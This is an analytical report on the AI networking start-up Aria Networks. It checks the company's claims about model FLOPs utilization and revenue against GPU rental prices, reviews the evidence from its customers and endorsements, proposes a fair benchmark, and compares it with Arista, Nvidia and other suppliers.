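Products followed in the autumn. *Arista takes Ethernet into the rack, and the network becomes the backplane* (Kerravala, 2026) reports that Arista's new ESUN design connects up to 144 accelerators through a single layer of switches and up to 1,024 across racks. It lists AMD, Meta, Microsoft and Qualcomm among the partners, but not Nvidia or Google. *Arista steps up its Ethernet challenge to Nvidia's AI scale-up networking fabric* (Cooney, 2026) calls the design an alternative to proprietary links such as NVLink.

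Ethernet is also absorbing a rival open standard, UALink, which AMD and others created to compete with NVLink. AMD's Helios rack carries UALink traffic over Ethernet, according to AMD's *AI Networking Built for Scale*. The chip company Marvell has given up on switches built specifically for UALink and will concentrate on Ethernet-based designs, Shilov reported on 4 December 2026 in *UALink adopters drop the technology as Marvell cancels native UALink switches*.

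These developments make Aria's scale-up ambitions more realistic for AMD and custom chips than for Nvidia's or Google's chips. In his interview with Pulse 2.0, Karam didn't name an accelerator that uses Aria's network for scale-up. Neither that interview nor the April release mentions ESUN, UALink or Ultra Ethernet.

### What Aria has documented

Aria's most specific support comes from AMD. In the April release, an AMD director says the Pollara 400, "deployed with Aria Networks", helps customers achieve better performance and more control. The statement confirms that the two products have run together somewhere, but it doesn't give the number of GPUs, a measured speed or a customer's name.

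Other switch makers have published much more about the same NIC. Nokia tested the Pollara with MI300X GPUs on two models of its own switches and reported results for individual exchanges, including all-to-all. Juniper Networks' *AI Data Center Network with Juniper Apstra* (2025) covers AMD GPUs with both Broadcom and AMD NICs, including about 90 pages on the NICs' congestion settings. The suppliers ran these tests themselves, but a customer can repeat them.

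AMD tested the Pollara with 16 GPUs and a switch based on Broadcom's Tomahawk 4, an older chip from the same family as those in Aria's switches. Basic compatibility between the Pollara and Aria's switches is therefore plausible, but this evidence doesn't show how well they perform together at scale.

The release also quotes Positron, which makes inference accelerators and says Aria's network lets them perform as designed. Positron offers no measurements either. The release includes no statement from Nvidia or Google. Nvidia's absence matters little, since its NICs use standard RoCE and many companies connect them to other makers' switches. Aria has only asserted that it supports Google's chips.

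### Replacing Nvidia accelerators with AMD ones

Suppose an operator has 128 servers with eight Nvidia H100 GPUs each, or 1,024 GPUs in total. Each GPU has its own 400G ConnectX-7 NIC. With Aria's 64-port 800G switches, each leaf switch can split 32 of its ports into two 400G connections each, enough for 64 NICs, and use the other 32 ports to connect to spine switches. The network needs 16 leaves and 8 spines. The operator then replaces all the servers with AMD MI300X servers, which also have eight GPUs and eight 400G NICs each.

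| Part | What happens to it |
|---|---|
| 24 switches and their software | Stay |
| 512 cables between leaves and spines, with 1,024 transceivers | Stay |
| Fiber from leaves to servers | Stays if the new NICs use the same optical type |
| Transceivers in the NICs | May change, because the plug can differ |
| NICs | Change to AMD or Broadcom models, or remain ConnectX-7 |
| Congestion settings | Need new tests, especially with new NICs |
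| NVLink inside each server | AMD's own links replace it |
| NCCL and programs written for Nvidia GPUs | Change to RCCL and AMD's software |

The claim Babu reported is well supported here because the operator keeps every switch. The difficult work is in the software and tuning.

But the same operator could get this result without Aria by keeping Arista's or Nvidia's switches. AMD's list also includes the ConnectX-7 for InfiniBand, so an operator with an InfiniBand network could keep it by ordering AMD servers with Nvidia NICs. Spectrum-X customers who changed to AMD's NICs would still have working Ethernet, but would have to replace the load balancing that Nvidia's switches and NICs do together.

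Moving to a new generation of chips can disrupt the network more than switching to a new chipmaker. If the replacement GPUs have 800G NICs, each leaf can serve only 32 of them at full speed. The operator then needs either 32 leaves and 16 spines, which is twice as many switches as before, or 24 of Aria's newer 128-port switches. An operator that replaces GB300 racks with AMD's Helios also removes all the NVLink switches along with the old racks.

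### Aria's own dependence on Broadcom

Aria promises "no vendor lock-in" in its release, yet all three of its switch models use Broadcom chips. If Broadcom raises its prices or delivers late, Aria has no other chip to offer. Many of Aria's rivals also buy from Broadcom, but a large, established customer is likely to get better terms than a start-up.

Aria's telemetry code makes it harder to use another company's switch chip. The code runs inside the chip, according to Network World, so Aria would have to adapt it to different counters and processors, then retest the network's automatic adjustments. SONiC doesn't tie Aria to one company's chips, since Dell runs it on Nvidia's switches.

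Customers face a similar limit with Aria. They can choose their accelerators and NICs. If they left Aria, they might be able to install another version of SONiC on the switches, but they would lose Aria's telemetry and agents.

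## Would a better network pay for itself?

A network costs far less than the accelerators it connects, so even a small rise in their output can be worth more than the network. Aria uses this argument to sell its network. In April 2026, Network World reported Aria's estimate, from its own modeling, that raising model FLOPs utilization (MFU) by 3% across 10,000 accelerators would bring in about $49.8 million more a year, or 7.9% more revenue. The arithmetic is sound, but the result depends on a high price for the accelerators' output and on an MFU gain that Aria assumes.

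### From 3% to $49.8 million

If MFU rose by 3% of its old value, output would also rise by 3%. A 7.9% rise means that Aria is counting percentage points, and the starting value follows from the two numbers:

3 ÷ 0.079 ≈ 38%

MFU therefore goes from 38% to 41%. If 7.9% of the cluster's revenue is $49.8 million, the total is about $630 million a year, or $63,000 per accelerator. The operator therefore has to average $7.20 an hour per accelerator over all 8,760 hours in a year, including those when the accelerator is broken or has no customer. If it sells only 80% of the hours, it needs $9.00 for each one.

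Aria's base of 38% is in the middle of Karam's range for training. But operators sell tokens from inference, where he says MFU is often below 30%. Three points on a base of 30% would be a 10% gain, so Aria's choice of base makes the estimate more modest. However, three points may be harder to gain from a better network in inference, because memory often limits the accelerators there.

Another Aria figure that doesn't fit comes from Matt Free of its sales team, who said on the podcast *Building the AI Factory* (2026) that a 1% improvement in MFU can raise revenue by 5% to 6%. The podcast is produced by EPS Global, a distributor that has begun to sell Aria's products. Raising MFU by one percentage point from 38% would add only 2.6% to revenue. For one point to add 5% to 6%, MFU would have to start between 17% and 20%. Free may have been thinking of profit. If half of revenue is profit and costs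 stay the same, 2.6% more revenue means about 5% more profit.

### The calculator on Aria's website

The company's home page, Aria's *Intelligence at Every Layer*, has a calculator under the heading "The network that pays for itself". It gives this example:

| Item | Value |
|---|---|
| MFU improvement, from a 43% baseline | 3.0% |
| Token efficiency | +7.0% |
| Reclaimed annual revenue | $4.4 million |
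| Network cost | $6.5 million |
| Years to recoup | 1.5 |
| MFU improvement to cover five-year cost | 0.9% |

The $4.4 million estimate is less than a tenth of the $49.8 million one, mostly because the cluster is smaller. An increase of three percentage points from 43% is a 7.0% gain, so a gain of $4.4 million implies total revenue of about $63 million. At $63,000 per accelerator, that revenue would come from 1,000 accelerators. If the cluster had 10,000, each would earn only $0.72 an hour, a tenth of what Aria assumes in its other estimate.

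The network therefore costs $6,500 per accelerator. One point of MFU brings in about $1.47 million a year across the cluster, so it takes 4.4 years to recoup the $6.5 million. Aria Networks claimed in its April release that a 1% improvement in MFU "recoups the entire cost of the network", but didn't say over what period. The claim is true over five years, the period Free mentioned, but recouping the cost in one year would take a 4.4-point improvement.

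According to the release, the network also makes up 10% to 15% of the cluster's total cost. Karam gave theCUBE a wider range of 5% to 15%, with 10% as a rough middle. One point of MFU earns about $7,300 per accelerator over five years, so the release's two claims can both be true only if the whole cluster costs at most $73,000 per accelerator with the network at 10% of the total, or $49,000 with it at 15%.

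New clusters may well cost more than that. According to *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in October 2026 that a gigawatt of AI infrastructure costs about $50 billion. Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators, which include the B200 and B300, need roughly 2 kilowatts each, counting their share of the servers and cooling. A gigawatt would then run 500,000 of them at a total cost of $100,000 each. If the network accounts for 10% of that, it costs $10,000 per accelerator and needs 1.4 points to pay for itself in five years. At 15%, it needs 2.0 points. The calculator's $6,500 would be 6.5% of the total, which is within Karam's range but below the release's.

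### Is $7.20 an hour realistic?

Rental prices are the easiest check. Silicon Data lists rental indexes for several chips alongside its *LLM Token Expenditure Index (SDLLMTK)*. EconoTimes reports other measures in *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) and *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026).

| Accelerator | Rent per hour | Date in 2026 | Source |
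|---|---|---|---|
| B300 | $10.85 | 28 November | EconoTimes |
| B300 | $7.59 | 21 November | Silicon Data |
| B200 | $9.52 | 28 November | EconoTimes |
| B200 | $6.94 | 21 November | Silicon Data |
| H100 | $3.53 advertised, $2.74 paid | Mid-October | EconoTimes |
| H100 | $3.10 | 21 November | Silicon Data |

Aria's $7.20 is reasonable for a B200 or B300 at these prices, but it is more than twice the rent for an H100. The two B200 figures differ by more than a third, far more than the 4.7% rise that EconoTimes reported for the week. Differences in method probably matter more. For example, advertised rents for the H100 were 29% higher than what customers paid.

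These are mostly prices for short rentals, but Aria's claim about 1% holds only if the price lasts five years. Cape Fear Advisors compared what operators earn per megawatt under contracts of different lengths. At 2 kilowatts per accelerator, contracts of three to six months bring in about $9.13 an hour per accelerator, while five-year contracts bring in between $2.21 and $4.27. In these examples, an operator can currently earn more than $7.20 an hour only on shorter contracts, which leave income in later years uncertain.

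Accelerators also lose value when newer ones appear, as the gap between the H100 and the B200 shows. If revenue per accelerator starts at $63,000 and falls by 20% a year, five years of revenue equal only 3.4 years at the starting level. The break-even in Aria's calculator then rises from 0.9 to 1.3 points.

Token prices are harder to compare with Aria's figure. Silicon Data's index, which averages the price of a million tokens weighted by how much customers use each model, stood at $0.65 on 21 November. At that price, earning $7.20 an hour from an accelerator means selling about 11 million tokens, or 3,080 per second. An accelerator that produces 2,000 per second would earn $4.68 an hour. Small models can run much faster and large ones much slower, but their prices differ too, so the average isn't enough to check Aria's figure for a particular cluster.

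The index does show how quickly prices can move. It fell 18% in a week, from $0.79. An operator whose own prices fell by as much would earn 11% less, even if it produced 7.9% more tokens. But the index also falls when customers switch to cheaper models, so some operators may not have cut their prices.

### Can the operator sell the extra tokens?

Karam says in the April release that "a 10% gain in tokens per second is a 10% gain in revenue". That is true if customers buy all the extra tokens at the old price. One cluster of 10,000 accelerators is too small to affect the market price, but if most operators improved their networks, competition would probably push prices down, and much of the gain would go to customers.

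Evidence on GPU rental demand in late 2026 is mixed. CFi.CN's *AI核心指标尚未亮红灯 GPU租赁需求韧性超预期* (2026), a Chinese market report of 4 December, cites data from the index provider Ornn showing that the hourly rent for a B200 GPU rose from $6.38 to $8.92 in three months. It finds no sign that rental demand is disappearing, but notes that token use is growing more slowly.

Other reports are less favorable. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden oversupply, and its *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don't Need* cites brokers who say some start-ups committed to too many servers. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that SpaceX, which rents out accelerators, cut its price for Blackwell chips from $15.50 to about $11. Even the reduced price is well above $7.20, so these reports cast more doubt on Aria's later years than on its first.

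An operator without buyers for more tokens could still produce the same number of tokens with fewer accelerators. At an MFU of 41%, about 9,270 accelerators do the work that 10,000 do at 38%. An operator planning a cluster could buy about 730 fewer, but one that has already bought 10,000 would save little more than electricity.

Revenue may also depend on more than the total number of tokens. Karam told theCUBE that the right measure varies by cluster: cost per million tokens for simple requests in large volumes, tokens per second for each user in interactive services, and tokens per watt where electricity is the limit. Aria's revenue estimate best fits the high-volume case. In an interactive service, a better network might shorten the wait without producing more tokens, and the operator would then earn more only if customers paid for the speed or stayed longer because of it.

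### Could the network alone add three points?

Going from 38% to 41% means doing the same work in 7.3% less time, so the accelerators must be losing at least that much time to network problems that Aria can prevent. This is possible in a badly balanced network. In the earlier example where collisions halved network throughput, the cluster lost about 9% of its output. But ByteDance's well-tuned clusters lost very little time to slow communication.

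Automatic tuning alone would probably add less. PARALEON's best result would mean about 1.7% more output for a job that spends 10% of its time waiting. On the calculator's base of 43%, that is 0.7 percentage points, just short of the 0.9 needed to cover the network's whole cost over five years.

Other suppliers make similar calculations with different assumptions. Hedgehog, which sells a rival network, assumes that a "DIY" network lowers MFU from 85% to 70% and that its own network causes no loss. Moving from 70% to 85% would raise output by 21%. At Aria's figure of $63,000 in revenue per accelerator, this would be worth about $13,500 per accelerator a year, nearly three times as much as Aria's three-point gain.

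Hedgehog's starting figures are too high to be realistic as MFU, because even Karam's range for training ends at 45%. Hedgehog supports its claim with a test in which its network reached 392 of 400 gigabytes per second. The test shows that the network can move data at nearly full speed, but not how close the accelerators come to their peak. Aria's assumption of three points is much more cautious, but both companies' assumptions depend on how bad the customer's existing network is.

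### Who gains when the cluster is rented?

In its estimate, Aria treats the cluster's owner and the seller of the tokens as the same company, but they are often different. A neocloud, a company whose main business is renting out accelerators, may charge by the hour while its tenant runs a model and sells the output. If the neocloud pays for a better network that lets the cluster produce 7% more tokens, the tenant's revenue goes up but the neocloud's rental income stays the same.

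The neocloud can recover the cost if it can raise the rent. Spread over five years, $6,500 per accelerator comes to about $0.15 an hour. If the tenant earns $7.20 an hour from tokens, a three-point gain on a base of 43% is worth $0.50 an hour to the tenant, and the neocloud must collect 30% of that in extra rent to break even. A one-point gain is worth only $0.17 an hour, and the neocloud would need almost 90% of it.

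Whether the neocloud can get this share depends on the contract. With rentals of three to six months, it can soon ask for higher rent, provided it can show tenants that their jobs run faster. Under a five-year contract at a fixed rent, the tenant gets all the extra tokens until the contract ends. The neocloud might still benefit indirectly, for example by paying fewer refunds for outages or keeping tenants more easily.

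Tenants have good reason to want more tokens per hour, but may not have much money to pay for them. CFi.CN says rising rents and falling token prices have raised the number of tokens a tenant must sell to break even. At a rent of $6.94, a drop in the token price from $0.79 to $0.65 per million raised that number by about 22%, from 8.8 million to 10.7 million an hour. A 7% gain from the network would make up only a third of that increase.

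Free describes the network as a "revenue generator, not a cost center" and says that neoclouds' sales chiefs are interested in Aria. His description fits a neocloud that sells tokens itself, but one that rents out capacity by the hour earns more only if it can turn its tenants' gains into higher rents or fuller clusters.

### A smaller gain at a lower price

Aria's larger estimate, $49.8 million a year, falls quickly under more cautious assumptions. Assuming a gain of one point instead of three reduces it to $16.6 million, and also halving the hourly price reduces it to $8.3 million. At the calculator's price of $6,500 per accelerator, a network for 10,000 accelerators costs $65 million. Recouping that would take 7.8 years instead of 1.3.

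The general formula for the break-even is

points needed = MFU before × network cost ÷ (years × yearly revenue),

with both amounts per accelerator. The next table applies it to the calculator's cluster of 1,000 accelerators, with a base of 43% and a $6.5 million network. It assumes that the price stays constant and that the extra tokens add nothing to the running costs.

| Revenue per accelerator-hour | Basis | Yearly value of one point | Years to recoup with one point | Points needed over five years |
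|---|---|---|---|---|
| $9.52 | B200 rent on 28 November | $1.94 million | 3.4 | 0.7 |
| $7.20 | Aria's estimates | $1.47 million | 4.4 | 0.9 |
| $4.27 | Highest five-year contract in Cape Fear Advisors' comparison | $0.87 million | 7.5 | 1.5 |
| $2.74 | H100 rent paid in October | $0.56 million | 11.6 | 2.3 |
| $2.21 | Lowest five-year contract in the same comparison | $0.45 million | 14.4 | 2.9 |

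The H100 row is probably too pessimistic, because H100s usually have slower NICs and need a cheaper network. Even so, a one-point gain pays for the whole network within five years only at prices close to today's short-term rents for Blackwell chips. A three-point gain does so at every price in the table, but only barely at the lowest price.

### The whole network or the difference?

An operator thinking of replacing a working network should compare the expected gain with the whole cost of the new network, plus the output lost during the change, minus whatever it can get for the old switches.

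Buying more accelerators might be a better use of the money. CFi.CN estimates that at current rents, a cloud provider recovers the cost of its chips in about nine months. By Aria's calculation, the network takes 18 months to pay for itself, even with a three-point gain. But more accelerators need more electricity and space, and CFi.CN warns that the supply of chips may outgrow data centers' capacity to install them. An operator that has run out of power can still use a better network to get more tokens from the accelerators it has.

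The operator of a new cluster has to buy a network anyway, so only the difference in price matters. Suppose Aria's network costs 10% more than a rival's, or about $650 per accelerator. At $7.20 per accelerator-hour, Aria's network would have to raise MFU by only 0.09 points more than the rival's to cover the difference in five years. At $2.21, it would have to raise MFU by 0.3 points more. If Aria's price is the same or lower, any advantage in MFU is a net gain.

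This makes the financial hurdle much lower than in Aria's own calculation, but the gain also has to be measured against a well-tuned Arista or Nvidia network. A three-point improvement over a neglected network doesn't help Aria's case if one of those would bring the same improvement.

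## What is known about results in customers' clusters?

Aria says customers use its network in production, but there is no published measurement from a customer's cluster. As of early December 2026, the public evidence consists of Aria's own statements, nine outside comments in its April release, and two demonstrations.

### From first orders to production

On 7 April, Aria Networks wrote that it had orders and was "actively deploying". The oldest order was less than three months old, so most of this work was probably still installation. DataCenterNews described the company at the time as moving from product development to deployments. TelecomTV's *Deep Networking specialist raises $125m* pointed out that Aria had not named any customers.

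Karam went further in September, when he told Pulse 2.0 that the platform was "live, shipping, and serving customers" and that Aria had moved into customer production. This is a stronger claim than an order or an installation, because a production network carries work that somebody depends on. But he didn't say how large these networks were. A production network can connect 16 accelerators or 10,000, and the problems that Aria promises to solve are much worse in large clusters.

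Karam said Aria was not disclosing revenue, so the scale of its deployments can't be roughly estimated by dividing sales by the calculator's price of about $6,500 per accelerator. Private start-ups often keep revenue secret, so his refusal is only weak evidence of whether those deployments are large or small.

Karam also said that Aria is "careful about protecting customers' production data". That is reasonable, since an operator may not want competitors to know how well its accelerators run, but a customer could let Aria publish a percentage gain without naming the customer. In April, the only gains Aria could offer came from its own modeling, Network World reported, and it had had little time to measure any. When theCUBE asked Karam for an update in the summer, he said the company was "doing great" and compared its speed with the years his earlier companies had needed to win a first order,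 but he mentioned no customer or result. By September, about seven months after Aria's first order, he still gave no measured gain.

The way Aria sells may partly explain the missing names. Karam told CRN in April that Aria works with systems integrators, companies that build clusters for neoclouds, and providers of managed AI infrastructure. Some of these partners also supply the computers and storage, and Aria adds the network. The buyer may therefore be assembling the cluster for another company, which will operate it and find out whether jobs run faster.

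Narcisi repeated this description of Aria's partners on 4 December without naming a customer or a cluster size. No benchmark entries or independent tests of Aria's network are known, and no outages have been reported. The lack of reported outages is not evidence of reliability, since operators seldom publicize failures and outsiders don't know which clusters use the network. Other young suppliers have been more open. DriveNets' *Optimal AI Performance per Watt for AMD Instinct Clusters*, published in November 2026, names the customer, Bentaus, and gives the cluster's size, 2,560 GPUs.

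### Nine endorsements

Nine people from outside Aria praise it in the April release, in addition to its two investor-directors.

| Organization | Business | What the comment says about use |
|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | Sells Aria its switch chips | Nothing about customers |
| Amphenol | Sells connectors and cables | Is "pleased to partner" with Aria |
| AMD | Sells accelerators and NICs | Its NIC is "deployed with Aria Networks" |
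| Supermicro | Sells servers and switches | Nothing about customers |
| Positron | Sells inference accelerators | Aria lets its hardware perform as designed |
| San Francisco Compute | Runs a marketplace for GPU capacity | Is "excited to partner" with Aria |
| Blackfuel | Manages AI clusters | Reports "measurable savings" but doesn't name Aria |
| Dell'Oro | Researches the networking market | Nothing about customers |
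| SemiAnalysis | Researches chips and AI data centers | Nothing about customers |

Blackfuel comes closest to reporting a result. Its founder, Dali Kilani, says that his company could not see what was happening in its networks and that an "AI-first, autonomous approach finally gives us control and measurable savings." He doesn't say how large the savings were or how Blackfuel measured them.

Karam seems to have retold this comment to Pulse 2.0 in September, but he attributed it to "Managed Inference Providers" instead of Blackfuel. He also said that Aria's approach "has the potential to" give them control and savings, whereas the April version described these benefits as already achieved. Karam may just have been speaking cautiously, but a measured saving would have been his best answer to a question about customer success. It is therefore safer to treat Blackfuel as a prospective user than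 as proof that the product works.

San Francisco Compute lets customers sell back GPU time they don't need and helps neoclouds find long-term buyers. Its chief technology officer, Eric Park, wants to "securely deliver precisely allocated compute", which is a different goal from raising model FLOPs utilization (MFU). When several customers share a cluster, the network has to keep their data separate and stop one customer's traffic from slowing another's job. An operator could test for such slowdowns by timing a job alone and then while another job generates heavy traffic. Park doesn't say whether any of Aria's switches are running yet. Their buyer might be San Francisco Compute or a neocloud that sells through its marketplace.

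Positron may use Aria's network, but it also supplies accelerators, which sell better if customers can connect them well. Its founder, Thomas Sohmers, praises Aria for optimizing model bandwidth utilization, the share of memory bandwidth in use, as well as MFU. A network can raise this share only by reducing the time memory sits idle while the accelerator waits for data from elsewhere. Sohmers doesn't say how much of that time Aria recovered. In September, Karam called both Positron and San Francisco Compute customers, but in their own comments, both companies call Aria a partner.

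The four larger suppliers all stand to gain if Aria sells more switches. Only AMD mentions a deployment, and it gives no details. Amphenol says detailed telemetry from transceivers and cables is critical to Aria's approach, which is plausible, but Amphenol makes those parts. Prakash Sripathy of Supermicro, drawing on his experience designing networks for AI clusters, says he is "personally impressed" by Aria's use of prediction. His opinion of the design is informed, but he doesn't claim that Supermicro has tested it.

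The two analysts are less directly involved in the sale, although research firms often have equipment makers as clients and Aria hasn't said whether it is a client of either analyst's firm. Sameh Boujelbene of Dell'Oro describes what Aria designed the network to do. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis makes a stronger claim, that Aria "is solving the AI connectivity bottleneck", but cites no measurement.

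### Two demonstrations

At Aria's launch event, the system traced a slow training job to a 200-microsecond congestion event. Karam told Pulse 2.0 that watching customers and operators react to the demonstration was his favorite memory from building the company. It is evidence that the software can turn data from several systems into an answer that an operator understands.

It is much weaker evidence that the answer was right. A full two-tier network of 128-port switches has 24,576 switch ports. If each port had one such event a minute, the network would have about 410 every second, and some of them would coincide with any slow job. To show that one event caused the slowdown, somebody would have to remove it and check that the job sped up. Karam doesn't say what happened to the job afterward, whether it ran in a customer's cluster, or whether Aria had prepared the fault.

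Even a correct diagnosis in a demonstration with one fault would be weak evidence that the system is reliable, because a system that finds the right cause only half the time has a 50% chance of passing.

Aria had shown its switches earlier, in November 2025, at SCinet, the SC25 conference's network. SC25 reported that 38 industry partners contributed loaned equipment and services worth more than $66.5 million, so taking part in SCinet doesn't count as a sale. SCinet's external links carried up to 13 terabits per second in total, about a quarter of what one of Aria's 800G switches can handle. Traffic inside the show may have been heavier, but Karam hasn't said what Aria's switches carried. The event shows that Aria had working hardware before its first order.

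### A fair comparison

A convincing test would run the same jobs on the same accelerators and NICs, first over a rival's switches and then over Aria's, with Broadcom's Tomahawk 5 chip in both, so that the only difference is what Aria adds. Arista would be a suitable rival because it also sells switches with that chip. For 512 accelerators with 400G NICs, each network needs 12 switches with 64 ports, eight as leaves and four as spines.

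The rival's engineers should get as much time to tune their network as Aria's do. A week would be reasonable, based on Chen and colleagues' estimate for manual tuning. Otherwise, Aria could win just because the rival's network was running on poor default settings.

The test needs three setups:

1. the rival's network, tuned by the rival's engineers
2. Aria's network, tuned by Aria's engineers, with the automatic adjustments off
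3. Aria's network with the automatic adjustments on

Running Aria's network both ways separates the software's contribution from that of the hardware and the engineers. The testers should run the rival's network again at the end, in case the accelerators have slowed down or the room has warmed up.

The choice of jobs matters too, because a job that overlaps almost all its communication with computation will run equally well on any decent network. A good set would include a conventional model, a mixture-of-experts model with its experts spread over many racks, and an inference service that processes prompts on one group of machines and generates responses on another.

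The testers should record how long each job takes from start to finish as well as its MFU, because MFU leaves out the time lost to crashes. Suppose a job takes 100 hours at an MFU of 40%. A faster network that raises MFU to 41% would cut that to 97.6 hours, but if it also caused one extra crash that added three hours, the job would take 100.6 hours.

Each job has to run several times, because MFU varies from run to run. A common rule for comparing two averages is

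runs per setup ≈ 16 × (typical variation ÷ difference to detect)²,

which gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size. If MFU typically varies by 2% of its value, it takes about 12 runs per setup to detect a gain of one point on a base of 43%. Two runs would be enough for the three points that Aria assumes in its calculator.

Running three jobs in each of three setups, with twelve one-hour runs per combination, takes 108 hours. On 512 accelerators, at Aria's figure of $7.20 an hour each, this would cost about $400,000, plus the cost of the engineers and the borrowed switches. That is a lot for a small operator, but less than 1% of the $65 million that a network for 10,000 accelerators would cost at the calculator's price.

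A cheaper first step is to replace the accelerators with test equipment that imitates their traffic. Keysight's *Iteration-Based Collective Communication Benchmarking for AI Fabrics* (2026) describes how to do this for both training and inference. It treats training as a long series of repeated exchanges. For inference, a model of user behavior sets how many new prompts arrive each second. Each prompt triggers exchanges for every mixture-of-experts layer, with pauses to represent computation. The repetition matters for a product like Aria's because software that adjusts the network needs time to measure the traffic and react. Such a test can show which network moves data faster, but measuring MFU requires accelerators running a real model.

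Two of Aria's other promises need a larger or longer test. In its April release, Aria says operators can enlarge a cluster "linearly while maintaining peak MFU", so twice as many accelerators should produce twice the output. If MFU fell from 42% to 40% when the cluster doubled, output would rise by a factor of only about 1.9. Aria also says its system gets smarter as it handles more workloads. Testers could check this by repeating the comparison after three months to see whether Aria's lead had grown.

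### Faults on purpose

Aria's monitoring has little to detect in a healthy network, so the testers should also create faults without telling either supplier when or where. They could weaken the light in one fiber, limit a NIC to half its speed, swap two cables or turn off a spine switch. For each fault, they would record how long the system took to detect it, whether it identified the right part, and how much work the cluster lost before recovering.

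A handful of faults is not enough to tell a good system from a lucky one. To be 95% confident that a system correctly identifies at least 95% of such faults, the testers need 59 correct answers in a row, because a system that was right exactly 95% of the time would manage that in fewer than 5% of attempts:

0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 4.8%.

Some of the planted faults should be unrelated to the network. If a system mistook an overheated GPU for a network fault, for example, technicians would replace working parts. The testers also need periods with no planted faults, in which they count false alarms and any automatic changes that slow a job.

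## How does Aria compare with Nvidia, Arista, Cisco and other start-ups?

Aria's larger rivals already sell most of what it offers, and Arista does so on the same Broadcom chips. Aria may still offer more detailed measurements and more help from its engineers. Both matter most to neoclouds, which often lack the staff to tune a large network themselves. But neoclouds have reasons to be wary of a young supplier, and many depend on borrowed money.

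### A market of $200 billion?

Aria estimates that the AI networking market will exceed $200 billion by 2030. Narcisi gives the same figure, without a year, for the market that the start-up Eridu wants to disrupt.

As a rough check, a $200 billion networking market would require 27 to 40 gigawatts of new AI infrastructure a year. This assumes that a gigawatt costs about $50 billion to build and that the network makes up 10% to 15% of that, or $5 billion to $7.5 billion.

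Nvidia reported data center revenue of $107.6 billion for the three months to 25 October 2026, an annual rate of about $430 billion. If building a gigawatt costs $50 billion and customers spent all of it with Nvidia, that revenue would correspond to 8.6 gigawatts a year. Nvidia gets only part of the spending, so its customers must be building more. Construction would then have to grow less than fivefold by 2030 to reach even 40 gigawatts a year.

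Suppliers' own figures are harder to add up, because each company counts something different.

| Company | Latest figure | Period | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | $8.19 billion in sales | Three months to October 2025 | Ethernet, InfiniBand and NVLink equipment |
| Arista | $3.66 billion in sales | Three months to September 2026 | All products, including office networks |
| HPE | More than $3 billion in expected orders | Fiscal year to October 2026 | AI networks only |

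The Nvidia figure, from Constellation Research's *Nvidia's Q3 stellar as data center revenue up 66%*, is a year old. Networking then made up 16% of Nvidia's data center revenue, up from about 10% a year earlier. If the share has stayed at 16%, Nvidia now sells about $17 billion of networking equipment a quarter, almost five times Arista's total sales, and the gap is larger if the share has kept rising.

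Arista is also growing quickly. Its revenue rose 58% in a year, and it expects about $3.95 billion in the last quarter of 2026, according to Wheatley (2026) in *Supermicro and Arista Networks crush expectations as AI infrastructure wins again*. That would bring the year to about $13.4 billion, above the $12.6 billion Arista projected in August. Aria's $125 million funding round equals about three days of Arista's revenue.

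Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) now owns Juniper and with it Apstra, the company Karam sold. HPE expects its data center networking revenue to grow by roughly 50% a year through fiscal 2029, which would more than triple it in three years (Cooney, 2026, *HPE's Rahim*). The HPE figure in the table is for orders, some of which will become sales only later.

At current rates, Nvidia and Arista together sell a little over $80 billion of networking equipment a year, if the estimate for Nvidia is right. That total would have to grow by about 25% a year to reach $200 billion in 2030. Aria's estimate is therefore plausible, although much of the spending would go to products that Aria can't replace, such as NVLink switches.

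Even 0.1% of a $200 billion market, or $200 million a year, would be a lot for Aria. At the calculator's price of $6,500 per accelerator, that would mean selling networks for about 31,000 accelerators. Aria's growth will depend much more on winning orders from its rivals than on the size of the market.

### Arista's version of the same idea

The difference between Aria's focus on the whole path of a transfer and established suppliers' focus on individual switches is smaller than Network World suggested. Bits in Flight's *Arista @ NFD40* (2026), a blog post by an engineer who attended an Arista presentation in the spring, describes Arista software that combines data from switches, job schedulers, servers and storage systems. The software accepts data from other companies' equipment through common formats, and operators can ask it questions in ordinary language, as they can with Aria's.

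The switches report every change in their state as it happens, such as a link going down. This differs from reading a queue's length every 100 microseconds, and Aria may well record short bursts of traffic in more detail. But Arista also has its hardware analyzer for those bursts, so a customer would have to test both systems on the same fault to find out how much Aria's extra detail helps.

Arista claims that better monitoring and tuning improved job completion time by 44%. If this means that a job took 44% less time, the cluster must have been losing at least 44% of its time to problems that the software could fix. If it means that the job ran 44% faster, the loss was at least 31%. ByteDance's study found that delays of all kinds wasted only 10.4% of GPU-hours, though a badly congested cluster could lose as much as either reading implies. The claim comes from a supplier's presentation,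 and the post gives no cluster size or baseline. It deserves as much caution as Aria's assumed gain of three percentage points in model FLOPs utilization (MFU).

Arista's lead in experience is easier to judge. Its chief executive, Jayshree Ullal, said in August that more than 100 customers had bought its AI networks, up from four or five in 2024 (Cooney, 2026, *Arista hits first $3B quarter as AI networking demand continues*). Aria hasn't named any operator that uses its network in production. Each large network exposes a supplier to new faults and combinations of equipment, so Arista has had far more chances to learn.

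Arista is also working to reduce the power that transceivers use, which Aria's software can't do. Bits in Flight estimates that an 800G transceiver uses about 30 watts and that a simpler design without the signal-processing chip uses roughly 60% less. A two-tier network has four transceivers per accelerator, so the simpler design would save about 72 watts per accelerator. If an accelerator and its share of the servers and cooling use 2 kilowatts, a site with a fixed power supply could run about 3.5% more accelerators. By comparison, raising MFU from 43% to 44% would increase output by only 2.3%.

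Aria's customers might also be able to get that saving, because Arista supports the design as an open standard. An operator short of power should compare Aria's promised gain with what it could get from different optics.

Arista thinks 800G is probably the last generation of transceivers that air can cool, but Aria sells its 1.6T switch in both air- and liquid-cooled versions. The 64 transceivers in one switch, at about 45 watts each, give off about 2.9 kilowatts of heat. If Aria's air-cooled version works reliably under full load, it would suit operators whose buildings have no liquid cooling.

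### Nvidia, Cisco and the rest

Nvidia's main advantage is that it already supplies the accelerators, so a customer can order the network at the same time, with software that displays counters from both switches and NICs. Aria has to persuade that customer to make a separate purchase and give up the load balancing that Spectrum-X switches and NICs do together. Aria has a better argument when the customer also wants AMD accelerators or doesn't want to depend on one company for everything.

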